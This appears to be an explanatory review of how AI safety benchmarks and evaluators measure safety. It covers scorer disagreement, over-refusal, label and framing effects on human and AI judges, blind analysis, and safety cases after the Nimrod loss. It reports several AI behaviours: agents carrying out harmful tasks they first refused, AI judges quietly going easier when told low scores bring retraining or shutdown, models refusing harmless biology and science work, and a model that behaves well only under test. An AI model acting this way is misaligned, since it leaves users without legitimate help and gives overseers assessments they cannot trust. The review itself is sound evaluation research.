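Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated a benchmark's questions from its scoring. They collected answers from 13 models to the questions in five benchmarks, all with harm categories drawn from AI companies' usage policies, and scored every answer by all five benchmarks' methods. The scorer from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, marked 97% of the answers to its own questions unsafe, while the other four scorers marked about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same answers unsafe.

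The scorers disagreed because their definitions of "unsafe" differed. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost any answer as unsafe, while the strictest of the others requires specific harmful details. Changing the scorer generally affected the results more than changing the questions did, though Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this finding suggestive because it rests on 13 models. Agreement between benchmarks also varied by type of harm. They ranked the models similarly for fraud, with an average correlation of 0.84, but the average was 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence, and 0.29 for privacy. A claim that one model is better than another at "privacy" may therefore depend on which privacy benchmark the speaker used.

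Wang and colleagues found that a program that always answers "unsafe" could outscore real models on R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of AI agents at work are safe or unsafe. The benchmark's main score, F1, combines recall, the share of unsafe records that are identified, with precision, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. The program has a recall of 1 and, because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527, or 0.69. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. The program's balanced accuracy, which gives the safe and unsafe groups equal weight, would be only 0.5.

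### Definitions and omissions

Some of this disagreement starts with how benchmarks define what they measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks of every kind. About 78% came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The reviewers cite "harmlessness" as a typical example from work on alignment. Only 53% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers intended, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

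Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026). The makers of 38% of them explicitly tied their definitions or measures to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Without a shared standard, two "safety" scores are hard to compare.

| Kind of risk | Benchmarks (of 210) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known, with fixed tests | 170 | Does a familiar jailbreak still work? |
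| Known in outline, with a search for new cases | 33 | Can an automated attacker invent a jailbreak that works? |
| Well documented in other research but seldom treated as a safety problem | 5 | Does the model fail on data unlike its training data? |
| Unforeseen | 2 | Do many AI agents together start to follow one another like a herd? |

Yu and colleagues sorted the 210 benchmarks by hand and describe their counts as indicative. They found that 68% tested only exchanges with one prompt and one response, and 79% relied mainly on pass and fail rates. Only 36 distinguished harms by severity, so on most of the benchmarks a rude joke and a working recipe for nerve gas could each count as one failure. Just 34% stated which risks they left out.

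### Refusal as a stand-in for safety

A model's refusal of harmful requests is often treated as a measure of its overall safety. Companies train models to refuse, and testers can easily count refusals. Yu and colleagues object to treating that count as a measure of harm in the world. In figures they cite, the model Claude 3 Haiku refused 95% of hateful requests and 85% of sexual ones. In a large collection of real conversations, sexual requests were about 42 times as common as hateful ones. At those rates, the model would answer roughly 130 sexual requests for every hateful one, although its refusal rates for the two look similar.

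Refusal may not be a single behaviour. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) looked for a single refusal behaviour in HELM Safety, Stanford University's leaderboard. Four of its datasets seemed to test whether models refuse harmful requests. On three of them, models passed 92–94% of the items on average, so the scores did little to distinguish between models. That left HarmBench, which had results for 81 models on 398 usable items.

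Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them. They did clearly better with three numbers per model than with one, which suggests that the results don't reflect a single tendency to refuse. The three numbers covered direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The copyright items make up a quarter of the test, and passing them probably depends mostly on how much text a model has memorised. On a single overall score, a model could therefore look better at refusing to help terrorists because it has memorised fewer books. Leaving out the copyright items reduced the advantage of separate numbers but didn't remove it.

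A model can also avoid doing harm without refusing. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), researchers sent GPT-6-Luna explicitly harmful requests. It gave harmful answers to 2.7% of them and explicitly refused only 46%, so at least half got neither a harmful answer nor an explicit refusal. When the same model ran inside DrugAgent, a system for scientific work, refusals fell to 8.7% and harmful answers to 1.3%. Anyone who looked only at refusals would have concluded that DrugAgent made the model much more dangerous.

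A test that stops at an agent's first answer makes the opposite mistake, because it counts a refusal as a success even if the agent later complies. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) tests agents over long tasks in which the pressure continues after the first refusal. GPT-4o initially refused 57% of the harmful tasks but later carried out more than a quarter of those it had refused. Mistral Large 3 reversed 60% of its initial refusals, and Claude Opus 4.6 reversed 8%.

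### The cost of refusing harmless requests

A chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect score for refusing harmful ones but would be useless. Researchers therefore built tests of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, many of which contain alarming words, and OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts. Desai and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

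*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects biologists, using 47 sets of three prompts about designing proteins. The task stays the same within a set, but the target changes from a harmless human protein to one from a dangerous microbe, and then to one under the strictest controls, such as a toxin. Nineteen models received every prompt five times. Kimi K2.6 refused about 95% of the time, so it must have refused more than four-fifths of the prompts about harmless proteins.

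Weidener and colleagues also calculated the share of highest-risk prompts that each model refused minus the share of harmless ones. A model that refuses everything or nothing gets 0. Grok 4.20 had the best result, 0.79, although it came only seventh for refusals overall, while Kimi K2.6 can't have scored above 0.2. Both models refused all 15 requests in a separate set that any model should refuse. A benchmark of only such requests would have rated them equally safe and would not have shown the difference that matters to a biologist. Even the better measure is debatable, because the highest-risk prompts in the main test describe legitimate research, and a scientist working on a vaccine might want those answered too.

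Models that obey fewer harmful instructions do not always refuse more harmless ones. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on harmful and harmless instructions for a robot that looks after patients. The correlation between obeying harmful instructions and refusing harmless ones was only −0.10, too small to distinguish from chance. This may be because ordinary instructions to a care robot are easy to tell from harmful ones, whereas OR-Bench and XSTest deliberately include harmless requests that look harmful.

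The label "over-refusal" has the same problems as "safety". Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite a study in which one model's refusal rate ranged from 13% to 58% depending on the over-refusal benchmark. Anthropic reported "very low rates of over-refusal" for Claude Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in outside testing, the model refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long pieces of work, where it flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology". The paper also says that Vals AI, an independent testing company, reported that the model refused nearly all questions on those two subjects.

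The findings are compatible because Anthropic's statement covered only the areas it listed. Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that counted each refusal as a failure and one that included answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, whenever Fable 5 refused. Anthropic said that in the next version, Fable 5.1, the classifiers that screen requests would still block some harmless uses as a precaution. A biologist choosing a model needs to know that, and wouldn't learn it from a low over-refusal rate on questions about bias.

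## How a label changes what human and AI evaluators find

Every benchmark score depends on a person or another AI model deciding which answers count as failures. An AI program's name could change those decisions even if the tests stay the same. Researchers have rarely studied this by varying the name, but they have varied the words around company accounts, computer code and chatbot replies while keeping the material itself the same.

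### Auditors who rated strength or risk

Companies protect their stock with internal controls, such as having two people count the warehouse separately. An auditor who thinks the controls are good will accept more of the company's figures and count fewer boxes herself. In *Debiasing Framing Effects in Auditors' Internal Control Judgments and Testing Decisions*, Emby and Finley (1997) gave practising auditors from two large firms the same description of a hypothetical client's stock controls, followed by the same evidence. They asked some auditors to judge how strong the controls were and others to judge how risky they were.

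The choice of question significantly changed the auditors' judgements, which were meant to determine how much testing to do. It shouldn't have mattered, because a strong control system is a low-risk one. Half the auditors in each group also had to rate the evidence, which significantly reduced the effect. Emby and Finley concluded that the bias is "easily induced, but is not robust", and that auditors' normal working practices may already counteract it.

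The experiment shows that changing the wording of a question can affect professionals even when the change adds no information. Since the client was hypothetical, the experiment can't show which question would have led auditors to find more errors. An evaluator could similarly ask how safe a chatbot is or how dangerous it is, and staff on a program called Safe AI will probably find the first question more natural.

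### Testers who check that a program works

Software testers tend to choose tests that show a program working, a habit called positive test bias. If a program calculates doses for patients weighing between 3 and 150 kilograms, a tester with this bias checks the doses for weights of 20, 50 and 80 kilograms. She is less likely to try zero, 2,000 kilograms or the word "heavy", although those inputs may be the ones that make the program fail.

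Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994), in *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, found this bias in every condition they tried. Expertise and a more complete specification (the document that states what a program should do) each reduced it somewhat. Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues (2005) review this research in *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals* and report about four tests designed to show that the program works for every test that challenges it.

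Some of this is sensible, because a dose calculator that fails at 50 kilograms is useless however it handles the word "heavy". But a tester who checks only ordinary use will miss the faults it doesn't reveal.

Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman asked testers to think aloud and found that they relied on the specification to decide what to check. According to the review, skilled computer scientists who had no specification made one up. An AI system seldom has a complete specification, so its evaluators also have to make up part of one. A name like "Trusted Assistant" could influence what they make up, though none of these experiments tested this. The testers were biased without any flattering label, so a label could at most make that bias worse.

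### Asking an AI model to verify or to find violations

AI models now do much of this evaluation work, and researchers can give a model the same item hundreds of times with different instructions, which would be difficult with human auditors. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to judge whether short pieces of code had security faults, changing the words around the code but not the code itself. Their main set contained 435 faulty C or C++ functions and 435 harmless counterparts.

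In one comparison, the prompt asked a model either to "verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines" or to "identify potential violations of secure coding guidelines". Average recall, the share of faulty functions that the models flagged, was 65% with "verify" and 85% with "identify". All eight models flagged more faulty functions with "identify". The gap was largest for Qwen3 Coder, at 30 percentage points, and smallest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 6.

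Most of the gap came from asking for violations, which raised recall by 16 points over a neutral prompt. "Verify" lowered recall by only 3.5 points, and three of the models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, did slightly better with "verify" than with the neutral prompt. An evaluator who asks for verification may therefore do about as well as one who uses a neutral prompt, but she misses the extra faults she would have found by asking for violations.

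Shahriar and colleagues point out that verifying compliance and identifying violations are different tasks, so the two requests are not logically equivalent. The result is therefore weak evidence of a framing effect in the strict sense, where only the description changes. It is better evidence that a name could affect an evaluation by changing the question evaluators try to answer.

Another comparison kept the task the same but added one of two sentences about why it mattered. One said that correctly identifying safe code keeps development running smoothly and prevents delays from false alarms. The other warned that missing a fault could lead to a security breach. Both sentences are true, and neither describes the code. The warning barely changed average recall, but the sentence about smooth development lowered it by 25 points. The models may have already assumed that breaches were bad, while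 the mention of delays may have given them a new reason to call code safe.

That result seems relevant to programs that test AI partly to promote it. The EU's draft guidelines, for example, said that trust would lead more people to use AI. A sentence like that in an AI evaluator's instructions could reduce the number of faults the evaluator finds more than the choice between "verify" and "identify" does.

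### Code that somebody has already marked "safe"

Shahriar and colleagues also told models that an automated security analysis had marked the code either SAFE or VULNERABLE. Faulty and harmless functions got the same mark, so it could not help the models tell them apart.

| Model | Recall with no mark | Recall when marked SAFE | Recall when marked VULNERABLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 91% | 82% | 91% |
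| LLaMA 3.3 | 52% | 28% | 69% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 33% | 20% | 46% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 39% | 21% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% | 61% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 88% | 93% |
| GPT 5.2 | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 82% | 85% | 76% |

The SAFE mark lowered recall by about 9 points on average. When the mark was present, six models found fewer faults, GPT 5.2 hardly changed, and Mistral found slightly more. The VULNERABLE mark made both GPT 5.2 and Mistral flag less code. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that the explicit claim led GPT 5.2 to treat it as unreliable, but they don't know why some models react this way.

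The wording of the mark also mattered. When the prompt said only that the code had passed the checks developers run before merging it, Mistral found 9 points fewer faults than with no mark, so its sceptical response seems to have been specific to the blunter word. For five other models, making the reassuring message less explicit reduced its effect from 11 points to 4. The name of a research program is vaguer still, so it may affect a single verdict even less.

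Someone who pays for a second opinion wants one that doesn't depend on the first. If the second reviewer finds fewer faults because the first found none, their agreement is weak evidence that the code is sound. The models could reasonably have given the earlier analysis some weight if they had been told how reliable it was, but the prompt didn't include that information.

The programmer's reputation also affected verdicts. On average, the five open-source models flagged 18 percentage points more of the faulty functions when the prompt attributed the code to a newly hired junior developer than when it named a principal security engineer. The gap was 24 points between a newcomer and a long-time contributor known for making code faster, although that reputation isn't a reason to think code secure. Claude seemed unaffected on average, but it cleared 12 faulty functions only when they were attributed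 to the expert and 15 only when they were attributed to the junior developer. An average difference near zero therefore doesn't show that a label had no effect on individual verdicts.

### A higher threshold or worse judgement

A label that lowers recall might make evaluators worse at telling faulty items from sound ones, or it might only make them less willing to flag anything. Distinguishing these requires both recall and the false positive rate, which is the share of sound items they wrongly flag.

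Suppose a reviewer gives each item a suspicion score and flags every item that scores above some threshold. The scores of sound items form a bell curve around 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The scores of faulty items form a curve of the same width around a higher average, called *d′* ("d-prime"). A higher *d′* means that the reviewer is better at discriminating between the two. It can be calculated from the two rates:

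*d′* = *z*(recall) − *z*(false positive rate)

Here *z*(*p*) is the point on the standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the curve below it. So *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(70%) is 0.52 and *z*(30%) is −0.52. Here are three invented results for reviewers who each examine 100 faulty and 100 sound items:

| Reviewer | Recall | False positive rate | *d′* | Faults missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
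| Low threshold | 70% | 50% | 0.52 | 30 | 50 |
| High threshold | 50% | 30% | 0.52 | 50 | 30 |
| No discrimination | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50 | 50 |

If a label raises a reviewer's threshold from the top row to the middle one, she is still equally good at telling faulty items from sound ones, but she misses 20 more faults per 100 and raises 20 fewer false alarms. For a medical chatbot, that would usually make the review worse, because a false alarm takes up a few minutes of a pharmacist's time and a missed fault could poison somebody. A manager could correct the higher threshold by telling her to flag anything that looks even slightly wrong. That instruction wouldn't help the reviewer in the bottom row, who does no better than chance at telling faulty items from sound ones.

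Shahriar and colleagues found that the words around the code mainly changed how readily the models flagged it. Across 48 combinations of model and wording, each 10-point change in recall went with a change of about 9.9 points in the false positive rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 51% of harmless functions when they were marked SAFE and 84% when they were marked VULNERABLE, but its *d′*, which measures how well it distinguished vulnerable functions from harmless ones, barely changed. It was 0.27 with no mark, 0.25 with SAFE and 0.26 with VULNERABLE.

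Extra flags often had nothing to do with the real fault. GPT 5.2 flagged nine faulty functions when told that a security expert had written the code. It had cleared all nine both with the neutral prompt and when told that the author was a junior developer. It identified the actual fault in two of them, was partly right in two more, and described a problem that didn't exist in the other five. All nine count towards recall, so recall overstates how much the reports would help a developer who relied on them.

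These models could barely tell faulty functions from harmless ones, so it is hard to conclude from their results that labels leave that ability intact. When asked to verify compliance, they flagged an average of 65% of the faulty functions and 66% of the harmless ones. When asked to find violations, they flagged 85% of each. The test was hard because a faulty function and its harmless counterpart can be almost identical, and the models had to explain each verdict in ten words or fewer. The experiment shows that none of the wordings made the models much better at the task, but it is weaker evidence that a label wouldn't harm a more competent reviewer.

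### False assurances and false alarms

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave AI models much more specific reassurance. They used functions from the same collection, PrimeVul, which pairs faulty code with its repaired version. They wrote an analysis program that lists a function's risky operations and the checks that protect each one. They then gave the models these notes along with the code, sometimes replacing true notes with false ones.

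Suppose a function takes a number from a file and uses it to pick a row in a table. If nothing stops the number from being negative, the function may read memory it shouldn't. A false assurance would be a note that line 12 checks for negative numbers when it doesn't. A false alarm would be a note on the repaired function that the check is missing. A model could disprove either note by reading the code. Liu and Gao ran 16,572 audits across 916 pairs of functions and 11 models or settings.

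The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the faults when given true notes about the relevant operations, but 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. The largest drops were 19 points, for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy on repaired code. They raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 67% to 79%, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

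The models' written answers suggest why. Deepseek-chat disputed a false alarm in 80% of its answers but a false assurance in only 28%. Given a false assurance, it tended to repeat the claim as fact and move on to another part of the code. Lack of ability wasn't the main reason, because when Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim in a separate request, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms.

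Liu and Gao measured the difference by how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim, compared with true notes:

asymmetry = (rise in "safe" verdicts after false assurances) − (rise in "vulnerable" verdicts after false alarms)

They devised this measure after seeing results from four models or settings, then wrote down a prediction, which held when they tried seven new models. False assurances moved the new models about 11 points towards "safe", while false alarms moved them about 6 points away from "vulnerable". The average asymmetry was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). One of the seven, Kimi K2.6, flagged nearly everything and hardly reacted to either kind of note. The size of the effect also varied with the code. False assurances made no difference to Qwen-Plus on the first set of functions but made it lose 11 points on another.

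In Liu and Gao's pilot study, deepseek-chat judged code less accurately when it received an analyser's notes as a checklist. They gave the model 30 pairs of functions and counted a pair as right only if it flagged the faulty version and cleared the repaired one. It got 10 pairs right without the notes, 11 with them, and only 5 or 6 with the same notes as a checklist, because it called more functions safe after dealing with every item. This was a small test of one model, but the result resembles the experiments in which auditors with fraud questionnaires rated a fraudulent company as less risky.

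### Where the two studies disagree

Shahriar and colleagues concluded that context mainly changes how readily a model flags code as vulnerable. Liu and Gao reply that if that were the only change, false alarms should push verdicts towards "vulnerable" about as strongly as false assurances push them towards "safe". In their experiments, false alarms often pushed verdicts towards "safe" instead. They argue that when a model can check a claim against the code, the claim's effect depends on whether the model checks it, which depends on whether the claim is reassuring.

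This is a good objection to the idea that every cue simply raises or lowers how often a model reports faults, but it doesn't show that reassurance makes models worse at discriminating between faulty and sound code. Liu and Gao gave false assurances only about faulty functions and false alarms only about repaired ones. Their experiment therefore measures recall under false assurance but not the matching false positive rate, and calculating *d′* requires both. To get that rate, they would also have to give the same assurances about sound code.

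The two studies also used different kinds of claim. A model can't check the word SAFE in a prompt against line 12, so it can only decide how much to believe it. A program's name is more like the word SAFE. A sentence in a company's report, such as "the model refuses requests for other customers' prescriptions", is more like Liu and Gao's assurances, because an evaluator could test it but might not bother.

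The models also had more room to get worse in Liu and Gao's experiment. Without any notes, deepseek-chat found 45% of the faults and flagged about 27% of the repaired functions, which gives a *d′* of about 0.5. Liu and Gao asked it to reason step by step, while Shahriar and colleagues limited explanations to ten words. Each account may be right for the conditions of its own experiment. Faults got through in both studies, so for someone deciding whether to release a system, the disagreement matters more for choosing a remedy than for judging the size of the problem.

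### AI models that judge other models' safety

Many safety benchmarks use an AI model as the judge. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether these judges respond to being told the consequences of their verdicts. Three models judged the same 1,520 replies, which ranged from harmless to plainly dangerous. In some conditions, the researchers added a sentence telling the judge that low scores would get the evaluated model retrained or permanently shut down. In another, they told the judge that high scores would get the model released to millions of people.

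The judges mostly became more lenient. The largest change was for subtly harmful replies, such as one that described dangerous reactions between household chemicals without safety warnings. One judge, a version of DeepSeek-R1, rated 33.1% of these unsafe under neutral instructions and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to release. A careful judge would instead become stricter, because a dangerous model does more harm if millions of people use it.

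Gupta and colleagues searched that judge's 4,560 written chains of reasoning for signs that it had considered the consequences, and found none. Their keyword search could have missed indirect mentions. Still, someone who read the reasoning to check the judge for bias would probably have found nothing wrong.

Their figures also give some evidence about the flagging thresholds of judges that could tell harmful replies from harmless ones reasonably well. When told that low scores would trigger retraining, the model Qwen2.5-72B flagged fewer subtly harmful replies (32.7% instead of 38.7%) and fewer harmless ones (7.3% instead of 10.0%). Its *d′* barely changed (0.99 before, 1.01 after), so it had only become less willing to flag. In the DeepSeek-R1 case, *d′* fell from 0.88 to 0.67, which suggests some loss of discrimination as well. But each figure is based on 150 replies, so chance could explain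 the difference.

The nearest evidence on the effect of names comes from *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude scored one another's writing under true labels, false labels or none. Text by Claude scored 60% under its own name and about 18% when labeled "Gemini". Gemini gave text by ChatGPT 60.7% when it was labeled "Claude". A product name can therefore change the score an AI judge gives to identical text. But "Claude" and "Gemini" already have reputations, so a new name like "Trusted Assistant" probably wouldn't have the same effect at once.

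Other labels have similar effects. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), most LLM judges gave higher marks to work labelled as their own and lower marks to work labelled as another model's, regardless of its true source. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges most preferred answers attributed to an expert, followed by those attributed to an ordinary human, an AI and an unknown source. Their explanations almost never mentioned the attribution.

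Most of these judges are older than today's leading models, but newer ones also respond to things that shouldn't matter. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports twelve tests of this. Among five judges from 2026, the median was 9.7 changed verdicts per 100 beyond what chance would produce, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o, from 2024.

### Rating the evidence and checking claims separately

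Telling AI judges to ignore the label is the simplest remedy, but it doesn't work reliably. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) showed judges a randomly chosen low score that an answer had supposedly received earlier. Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings after seeing it. Neither warning the judges to disregard the score nor asking them to reason step by step reduced the total effect, although the researchers tried these remedies on only a narrow part of the task.

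Liu and Gao got a similar result with instructions. In one version they rewrote each assurance as a claim "to verify", and deepseek-chat's recall under false assurances rose from 64% to 82%. When they repeated this on functions they hadn't used before, recall rose only from 38% to 45%, a difference that chance could explain. They had picked this version because it did best of four on the original functions, and picking the best result this way usually overstates the effect.

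They then moved the checking into a separate request. A model first compared every claim with the code and quoted the lines that confirmed or contradicted it. The auditing model received the notes and a list of the claims that the code contradicted. In a prespecified test on 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's recall under false assurances from 54% to 66%, and true notes remained as useful as before. Qwen-Plus's recall rose from 78% to 84% under false assurances and fell by 5 points with true notes, but neither change was statistically significant.

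In development tests, silently removing the refuted claims helped only about half as much as listing them. Printing the cited line of code next to a false assurance didn't help at all, even though the line plainly contradicted it. Having the model reach a verdict before it saw any notes gained only 5 points. Separate checking doubles the number of requests and is useful only for claims that somebody can check. A model can check whether line 12 tests for negative numbers, but it has nothing to look up for the claim "this is a safe system".

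The rating exercise that helped Emby and Finley's auditors may suit vaguer claims better. A pharmacist evaluating a chatbot could rate how serious each transcript is before she gives an overall verdict. If she then called a product with three serious transcripts safe, she would have to explain why. We don't know whether this would work on an AI judge, and the ratings wouldn't help if the label had already affected them.

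### Hiding the name from the evaluator

Evaluators can't respond to a name they haven't seen. In an essay in *Nature*, the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter recommended that many more sciences adopt a related practice, blind analysis. A computer disguises the data while researchers decide how to analyse them, and reveals the true results only when the decisions are final. In an interview with Stanford News (2015), MacCoun said the computer can add random noise, shift all the numbers or scramble the labels. Researchers may do more analysis once they have seen the true results, but they have to disclose that timing, which makes the analysis less credible.

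Blind analysis differs from a double-blind drug trial, in which neither the patients nor the experimenters know who is taking the real drug. The analyst may know exactly how the experiment worked but can't see whether a decision helps her favourite hypothesis. Evaluators of AI systems could use both ideas. A colleague could replace "Trusted Assistant" with "System K" in every document, and the evaluators could decide what counts as a failure before they see how many failures each system has.

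Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* explains that the method needs at least two parties, one to disguise the data and one to plan the analysis. For the pharmacy chain, a clerk could remove the chatbot's name from 200 transcripts and mix them with 400 transcripts from two competitors. The pharmacists would then grade all 600 without knowing which company made which chatbot. The clerk would reveal the names only after the pharmacists had handed in their grades.

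Blinding is easiest when people grade existing transcripts. It is harder when evaluators talk to the system, because the system's replies may reveal its name and an experienced tester may recognise its style. The person who plans the tests also needs to know what the system is for. Shahriar and colleagues make a similar point about code, where a description can contain useful information about what the code is supposed to do. Praise such as "trusted" can therefore be removed from the file, but a statement of purpose such as "answers customers' questions about medicines" should stay.

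Medical researchers once objected that blinding could endanger patients if nobody noticed a treatment was going wrong. MacCoun's answer was a separate monitoring team that can see everything. AI evaluators could do the same, so that if a pharmacist finds a lethal answer from "System K", the team can warn the company the same day.

Hiding the name wouldn't remove every effect described here. Evaluators asked to verify that System K meets the guidelines would still have a different task from evaluators asked to look for violations. Blinding also can't change a list of tests that somebody has already written with the name in mind. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) say that researchers should test how well blinding works instead of assuming it does. They also expect that people who can't see which result they are producing will find it easier to consider that they may be wrong.

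### From code and accounts to program names

The results about instructions probably transfer best, because an instruction to "verify" is much the same whether an AI model is checking a function or a transcript. The people who run a "trusted" or "safe" program may well write such instructions. If they instead ask evaluators to find violations, the program's name may do little harm. ARIA did roughly this when it set aside money for a team to attack the software its Safeguarded AI program was paying for.

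The results about marks apply less well to program names. The SAFE mark supposedly came from an analysis of that piece of code, while a program's name applies to everything the program does and usually comes from someone who hasn't examined the item. Evaluators also see the name for months or years, so they might stop noticing it, or it might gradually affect what they regard as normal. An experiment in which a model reads one prompt can't show which happens.

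Labels may also have larger effects in AI evaluation than in code review, because deciding whether a reply about chemicals is dangerous often takes more judgement than deciding whether a function can read memory it shouldn't. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, the largest shifts were on ambiguous replies. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that the random earlier score lowered ratings of code reviews by only 0.05 on a five-point scale, compared with about 0.3 for summaries, factual answers and creative writing. Even within code, Shahriar and colleagues found that a SAFE or VULNERABLE mark mattered more for faults that take several steps of reasoning to find than for those with an obvious pattern. A model that behaves well only when its input looks like a test would have one of the harder faults to find.

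The evidence about people is thinner and older. The auditors' bias shrank when they rated the evidence, and evaluators who discuss cases with colleagues may correct one another, which a single prompt doesn't allow. A label can also have the opposite of its intended effect, as it did with GPT 5.2 and Mistral.

Researchers could now test the effect of program names cheaply, at least with AI judges. They could take 500 transcripts with a known failure and 500 without one, and show each judge every transcript in three separate sessions, once with the header "Submitted to the Trusted AI Program", once with "Submitted to Program 12" and once with no header. Reporting recall and the false positive rate for each condition would show whether "trusted" changed the judges' threshold for reporting a failure, their ability to tell the two kinds of transcript apart, or neither. The same design would work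 for human evaluators, except that each person should see a transcript only once, because people remember what they have read.

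## How safety is assumed or questioned in written assessments

After an evaluation, someone has to record whether the system is safe enough to use. In the nuclear, rail, oil and defence industries, engineers usually do this in a document called a safety case. Critics have argued that this document encourages engineers to assume the system is safe when they are supposed to find out whether it is, and a British judge once proposed changing its name for that reason.

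### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British industry developed the idea after disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. The operator has to explain why its system is safe, whereas regulators previously checked mainly whether it had followed the rules.

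In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Richard Hawkins (2025) gives the example of an insulin pump. The engineer starts with the claim that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. She then specifies which pump she means and what counts as routine, and says that "adequately safe" requires every risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. Next she lists the hazards, which are blood sugar that is too low, blood sugar that is too high, and infection. She makes a separate claim about each and keeps splitting the claims into smaller ones until she can support each with evidence.

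Suppose one of the small claims is that the pump never gives an overdose, and the evidence is 1,000 hours of bench tests without one. A critic could produce a hospital's record of an overdose, which Hawkins calls a rebuttal because it contradicts the claim. She could also point out that the testers always used fresh batteries. That is an undercutting challenge because it weakens the reason for thinking the pump safe without showing that it is dangerous. Engineers often draw the whole argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), as a tree of boxes with the main claim at the top.

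### An aircraft that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's investigation of the loss, concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during the refuelling and reached a very hot pipe in the lower fuselage. Manufacturers had fitted the pipe in about 1969 and increased the danger with modifications in about 1979 and 1989.

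The Nimrod's safety case was finished 18 months before the fire. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the work, a Ministry of Defence team finished it, and another defence company, QinetiQ, was the independent adviser. The safety case listed a fire at the hot pipe as hazard H73, but much of its information about that part of the aircraft was wrong, as the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* explains.

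| What the safety case said | What was true |
|---|---|
| Equipment would detect and put out a fire there | There was no such equipment in that part of the aircraft |
| The pipe was in use only while the engines started | It was in use throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the pipe's surface cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some sections had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 and once a fortnight by 2006 |

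At one leak per million flying hours, the RAF would have needed more than 3,400 Nimrods in the air day and night to get 30 leaks a year. Any mechanic on the base could have corrected the leak rate, but nobody had involved the base in writing the safety case, and few people there knew it existed.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including H73. According to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the company deliberately didn't tell its customer how many it had left that way. The ministry's team later classed H73 as "tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

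Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they thought they already knew. But those 30 years also included plenty of evidence against the assumption, such as the leaks and a hot-air duct that burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, while people were still preparing the safety case.

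The assumption therefore came from the aircraft's record, and there is no sign that the words "safety case" contributed to it. Haddon-Cave also blamed budget cuts, constant reorganisation and outsourcing. Any influence from the name was probably small compared with these causes.

### The proposal to call it a "risk case"

Haddon-Cave found a dozen common faults in military safety cases, and repeated them to nuclear engineers in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). One was that the writers argued that a system was safe when they should have been asking what might make it unsafe. His Recommendation 22.2 was to rename safety cases "risk cases", to remind people that the job was "managing risk, not assuming safety". He also wanted the documents to be short, easy to understand and written in-house, with help from the people who flew and repaired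 the aircraft.

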